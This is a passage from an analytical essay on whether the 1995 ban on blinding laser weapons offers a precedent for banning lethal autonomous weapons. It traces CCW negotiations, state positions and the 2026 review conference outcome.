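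Wallach imagines an army loading a very crude walking robot with explosives and sending it by satellite navigation to an enemy outpost. While it is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians, and the robot explodes there as programmed. To prevent this, a treaty would have to require someone to check the target at the last minute. Such a rule would come close to covering cruise missiles, which armed forces already have in large numbers.

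Wallach wants states to put off an exact definition and first agree on the principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. They would then require military personnel to authorise each lethal attack in real time. Defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which targets incoming missiles, would be exempt, and states could add other exceptions later. Any state seeking one would have to show that the weapon was controllable and that someone would be accountable for it. This is a serious answer to the problem of definition, but it reverses the design of Protocol IV, which bans only one purpose-built type of laser. Military powers would also have a strong incentive to make the exceptions as wide as possible.

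Scharre and Lamberth see more hope in bans on particular uses. They compare artificial intelligence to electricity or the internal combustion engine. States in the late nineteenth century could not have kept industrial technology out of war, but they did ban exploding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from the historical record that simple, complete prohibitions usually last longer than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. They also think that a ban made in advance should depend on the weapon's intended effect, as the laser protocol does, because technical details will change. Wallach believes no nation should want autonomous weapons that can launch nuclear warheads. A ban on those weapons would be simple, though much narrower than the one Human Rights Watch and the clinic proposed.

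The contrast over verification is somewhat overstated. Scharre and Lamberth list several agreements without formal inspections, including the 1925 protocol against gas, and argue that states only need some way to observe whether others comply. For lasers, the evidence would be injuries to victims' eyes. But a burnt retina shows only that a laser did the damage, not that the laser was designed to blind, which is what the blinding-laser protocol prohibits. Rangefinders can also blind, as can dazzlers at close range. Investigators would need the device or its specifications, much as they would need the software of an autonomous weapon. The eye injuries would at least give them a reason to investigate, whereas an autonomous weapon can leave ordinary wounds.

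### Whether the ban came first, and whether it has held

In November 2015 both sides assumed that the laser ban had succeeded. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic wrote that blinding lasers "have never been produced or used in armed conflict", even by states outside the protocol. Crootof wrote that no state that had signed up to the protocol had ever violated it.

The claim about production appears to be wrong. The portable laser that a Chinese company advertised in spring 1995 was the ZM-87, made by the arms manufacturer Norinco. It weighed 35 kilograms without its battery, stood on a tripod, and could reportedly blind people at two to three kilometres and dazzle them at ten. Norinco reportedly built about 22 before production ended in 2000. Some accounts credit the protocol with ending production, although it does not forbid building the weapon. The memo's phrase "weapon still in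 development" is too strong, because a manufacturer was already offering one for sale. It would be more accurate to say that states banned the weapon before anyone was known to have used it in war.

States had tried preemptive bans before, with less success. Besides the balloon declaration, they agreed in 1899 to ban projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, but Germany exploited a loophole in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters. Eric Talbot Jensen (2015), in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict), treats the laser protocol as a rare exception. He thinks states should resist premature bans because existing law can guide the development of new weapons and because earlier warnings of catastrophe proved unfounded. That last claim is hard to accept for aircraft, given the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The failures of 1899 still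 matter because campaigners who cite the laser ban are choosing one of the best results from a small number of preemptive bans with mixed records.

On 9 December 2015, fifteen days after Crootof's reply, the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily reported that China had been updating its "home-made blinding laser weapons". The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Military Using Blinding Laser Weapons* called this an apparent violation of the protocol and quoted a US State Department official who expected all parties to uphold it. The same day another Chinese newspaper, Global Times, published drawings of lasers firing at enemy troops and named four models: the BBQ-905 Laser Dazzler Weapon, the WJG-2002 Laser Gun, the PY131A and the PY132A. It called the last two blinding laser weapons.

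These reports do not establish a violation. China accepted the protocol in 1998, but would breach it only by using such lasers in war or transferring them. Rick Fisher, an analyst interviewed by the Washington Free Beacon, saw a strong possibility that Chinese sellers were marketing the guns abroad, although the guns had not appeared at international arms exhibitions. He also called them dazzlers and noted that they were being portrayed as police equipment. A newspaper's label does not show whether the designers intended the guns to blind people permanently. The reports do weaken the memo's suggestion that stigma may have kept states from producing such weapons, because an army that felt much stigma would be unlikely to use the name in its own newspaper.

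Ships and bases have also been accused several times of pointing lasers at people. Jack Daly, an American naval intelligence officer, suffered eye injuries in a helicopter off Washington state in 1997, reportedly from a laser on a Russian ship, but the protocol was not yet in force. In 2003 North Korea, which had not joined the protocol, reportedly aimed a ZM-87 at two American Apache helicopters. It is unclear when or how North Korea obtained the device. If China transferred it, that would have been a breach only from May 1999, when the protocol began to bind China.

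In 2018 the United States said that lasers from China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. The Philippines said in 2023 that a Chinese coast guard laser had temporarily blinded crew members on one of its ships. In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea. That November, Britain said the Russian ship Yantar had directed lasers at Royal Air Force pilots. China disputed the accusations against it.

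None of these accusations proves that a state broke the ban. The CCW's rules on use apply in armed conflict, and the incidents happened outside open war between the countries involved. The harm reported in 2018 and 2023 was minor or temporary, which suggests dazzlers or ordinary laser pointers more than weapons built to blind. The protocol has no procedure for investigating complaints, so the lack of a proven violation is weaker evidence of compliance than it would be under a treaty with inspections.

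Better evidence that the ban has held is that there is no confirmed case, in more than thirty years, of an army using a purpose-built blinding laser in battle. Lasers have not been scarce. By 2014 people were pointing them at aircraft so often that the FBI was offering rewards to catch the offenders. Restraint also seems to extend to countries that had not joined the protocol when Watts listed them in 2015, including Egypt, Iran and Syria. Human Rights Watch and the clinic would attribute this partly to stigma. On Watts's account, armies would show the same restraint because an army with rifles has little need of a weapon that only blinds.

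## What states did with the precedent, 2015 to 2026

In November 2015 CCW states agreed to hold a third informal meeting instead of creating the expert group that Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had asked for. At that meeting, in April 2016, participants agreed to recommend a formal group, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament*, a chapter from the Russian think tank PIR Center. The review conference that December accepted the recommendation and decided to establish an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts, as recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017. Delegates from 86 countries attended, according to Teicher (2025), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*.

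States granted the memo's first request about a year late, and in 2017 the group met for five days rather than three weeks. They have never granted its second request, a mandate to negotiate a ban.

Nothing in this sequence shows that the memo had any effect. An expert group was an ordinary next step in the CCW, and even Crootof favoured one. Delegates already knew the laser protocol because it belongs to the treaty they were meeting under, so a government that cites it may never have read the memo.

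### China invokes the protocol and Russia resists bans in advance

China gave the clearest endorsement of the precedent in December 2016, at the conference that created the expert group. China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) supported a legally binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, "similar to the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons", to fill a gap in the law. Several of its reasons resemble the memo's. China doubted that the weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, thought they could not make decisions about proportionality, and expected them to make war cheaper and more frequent. It also rejected a common argument against a new treaty, that governments can review the legality of their own weapons. China pointed out that such reviews vary from state to state and that their findings are not binding.

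China did not mention the memo. After states adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, the Chinese delegation welcomed the fact that an inhumane weapon had been "prohibited before it had actually been used". "Precedent for Preemption" quotes this remark.

China's position was still far from the campaigners'. It dismissed "meaningful human control", the central phrase in their definition, as too vague, and wanted a strict account of what the human role should be. It also insisted on agreeing a definition before discussing anything else, which could postpone a treaty for years. The protocol China had in mind concerned use, so Protocol IV is a convenient model for a government that wants to keep developing a weapon while restricting how armies use it. China also saw some military value in autonomous weapons, which it described as especially suited to missions under nuclear, biological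 or chemical threat. Its paper is good evidence that a major military power took the precedent seriously, but only for a narrower treaty than the campaigners wanted.

Russia took the opposite view in a working paper dated 10 November 2017, three days before the expert group's first session. *Russia to the United Nations*, Defense One's news report on that session, quotes parts of the paper. Russia described the lack of working samples as the main problem in the discussion. It then rejected an argument for "preventive prohibitive or restrictive measures", saying autonomous weapons were "a by far more complex and wide class of weapons" that people understood only approximately. Defense One's quotation omits the words just before this, so it is unclear whether Russia named the laser ban. But "more complex and wide" implies a comparison with another weapon, most likely blinding lasers.

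Docherty and her colleagues had conceded the point about breadth in one sentence, and Crootof had developed it. The point about working samples goes further, because if states must wait until a weapon exists before they can discuss it properly, they can never ban one in advance. Russia also seemed less doubtful about the technology at home. Attendees told Defense One that Kalashnikov, the Russian arms maker, was already marketing weapons that could aim and fire autonomously. Sam Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, was more charitable and thought the Russians were themselves unsure how such robots would work in battle.

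Other governments took sides on a preemptive ban, but their reported remarks don't mention lasers. Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York* reports that in October 2017 Russia warned there against "preventive limitations or prohibitions", while Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan repeated their call for a ban. Acheson (2017), reporting from Geneva for a disarmament group in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, wrote that most states at the expert group's first session thought a legally binding instrument was the best option.

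Russia still opposes new rules, but it used to argue that it was too early for them and now argues that they are unnecessary. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, summarises its current position in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Russia accepts that a human must be responsible for any use of lethal force, but holds that each state should decide what form human control takes. It maintains that existing law covers whatever autonomous systems may emerge, and that well-designed ones could obey that law better than tired or frightened soldiers.

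China's position is less clear. In October 2026, ten years after calling for a binding protocol, it abstained when a UN General Assembly committee voted to urge CCW states to move on to negotiations. Its earlier call might have suggested a yes vote, but China may still want a protocol on its own terms.

### From "existing Protocols" to a draft

The expert group's official instructions also briefly allude to the precedent. In 2021 states told the group to consider possible measures, taking into account "the example of existing protocols" (United Nations, 2022). They kept the reference in 2023, when they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A Dutch ambassador read the mandate aloud in a speech and called it a carefully crafted formula (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

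The wording deliberately uses the plural "protocols", which lets a state that wants a ban cite the laser protocol and one that wants only limits on use cite the incendiary weapons protocol. Because the CCW's protocols on landmines and incendiary weapons restrict weapons that armies had used for decades, the wording doesn't commit any state to the idea of acting in advance.

The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to delegates preparing the review conference. The fullest account of the elements is in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group described a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening. It excluded cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses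 the specific target and the moment. The group also agreed that responsibility cannot pass to the machine, and that states should operate the weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and be able to switch them off where feasible.

This is an advance on 2017, when participants complained to Defense One that the chair had stopped them from discussing definitions. But the ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles. It had not agreed on what to prohibit, even though a ban on weapons with unpredictable behaviour had wide support.

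### Consensus in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. The main proposals differed on whether the result should bind anyone and on how fast to work, as the Japanese report shows from the conference papers:

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
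| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Protocol by 2028 | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

In 2024 the United States argued that the existing law of war provides the framework for these weapons, and that states should spell out how it applies. In its November 2026 paper it added practical reasons for avoiding a treaty, arguing that states could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and could follow it at once, without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

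Most states disagreed. On 29 October, 163 voted for the General Assembly committee's resolution, five voted against and nine abstained. The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign coalition that Human Rights Watch had once coordinated, counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Halfway through the conference, the coalition reported a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These figures measure different things, because a vote for negotiations does not commit a government to a binding treaty, and a government that supports a binding treaty may not want a complete ban.

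Magnus Løvold, a commentator who favours a treaty, followed the last night closely. He reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that early in the week a clear majority had backed a protocol by 2028. By Friday the text offered a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. That became a protocol, then an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the remaining proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that wording too. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

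The decision gives the expert group two more years to write an instrument, whereas its previous mandate was to write only a list of elements for one. The group must report in 2028 and recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. But the recommendation and any later protocol would each need consensus.

The same rule had not prevented agreement in 1995. States that wanted a stricter laser ban made concessions then too, but they got a treaty in return because the United States had dropped its opposition before the Vienna conference opened. In 2026 the majority was making concessions to governments that did not want any treaty, so the two sides could not settle on a weaker one.

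The comparison also bears on why the United States changed its position in 1995. Its delegate had cited the number of states that wanted a protocol, but in 2026 most states wanted negotiations and the United States still voted against them. That fits the view of Crootof and Watts that states renounced blinding lasers largely because they lost little by it. The evidence is imperfect, however, because a government that will not agree to an agenda may be obstructing the forum as much as the treaty. Russia had blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday, according to Løvold, and states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

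Some governments value the consensus rule because it gives the strongest military powers a reason to stay. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons without any human involvement, but that it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones and considered it important that countries with advanced technology take part. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so if Japan joined and Russia, China, North Korea and the United States stayed out, Japan would limit its own forces but not its neighbours'. Løvold concludes instead that states serious about protecting people must now pursue a treaty elsewhere. Such a treaty would probably have stricter rules but include fewer of the most important military powers.

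### Whether a ban could still come first

The memo described fully autonomous weapons as "years, not decades, away". Eleven years later, part of the technology is in service. According to *What are LAWS?*, an introduction by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, states are increasingly developing and deploying weapons with autonomous functions, and rudimentary ones have existed for decades. The office counts landmines among these, which detonate when triggered, with no operator present.

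Whether a ban could still be preemptive therefore depends on how it defines the weapons. A ban on every weapon that selects and engages a target by itself would come too late, but a ban on weapons that escape human control might not. In Ukraine, Mako writes, machine vision helps drones to navigate and recognise targets, but commanders still make the final decision to attack. Under the expert group's description, a drone that steers itself for the last stretch would fall outside the category if its operator had picked the target and the time. States could still act before armies remove that operator, but they would be banning some uses of a technology that soldiers already depend on while allowing others. The states in Vienna could ban blinding lasers without restricting rangefinders because a blinding weapon was a separate device.

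The war has also produced evidence against the argument that human compassion restrains killing. Mako describes Russian forces deliberately hunting civilians with drones that a pilot steers in real time, some through a fibre-optic cable that cannot be jammed. In 2025, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, a 120 per cent increase in total casualties over the previous year. An army that wants to attack civilians could also program a machine to do it, so this evidence does not show that autonomous drones would harm fewer civilians. But because pilots already control these drones, a rule requiring human control would leave some of the worst current drone attacks to the older law that forbids targeting civilians.

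Campaigners now argue mainly from urgency. After the November conference, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, warned that autonomous weapons technology "is being deployed on the battlefield". That nearly reverses the memo's premise that the weapons did not yet exist. In a briefing paper, Stop Killer Robots (2025) called for a treaty that keeps meaningful human control over force and combines prohibitions with regulations, which make sense only if states expect to keep some of the weapons.

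Human Rights Watch has also used precedents to make a treaty easier to draft. In a later report on what the treaty should contain, it proposed rules for all weapons that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor data, a category that includes some existing systems. The rules would require meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit the development, production and use of some of these weapons. For each element, Human Rights Watch offered a model from earlier law. Such models can come from any treaty, including one that states wrote after a weapon had already caused harm.

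The ICRC likewise wants states to ban two groups of autonomous weapons, those whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. On 21 November it regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to signs that artificial intelligence can act beyond the control of its developers and users. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on its law blog on 3 December, urged states to revisit the proposed ban on weapons that target people. Neither ban depends on the weapons being new, so states could adopt both even after armies had begun to use them.
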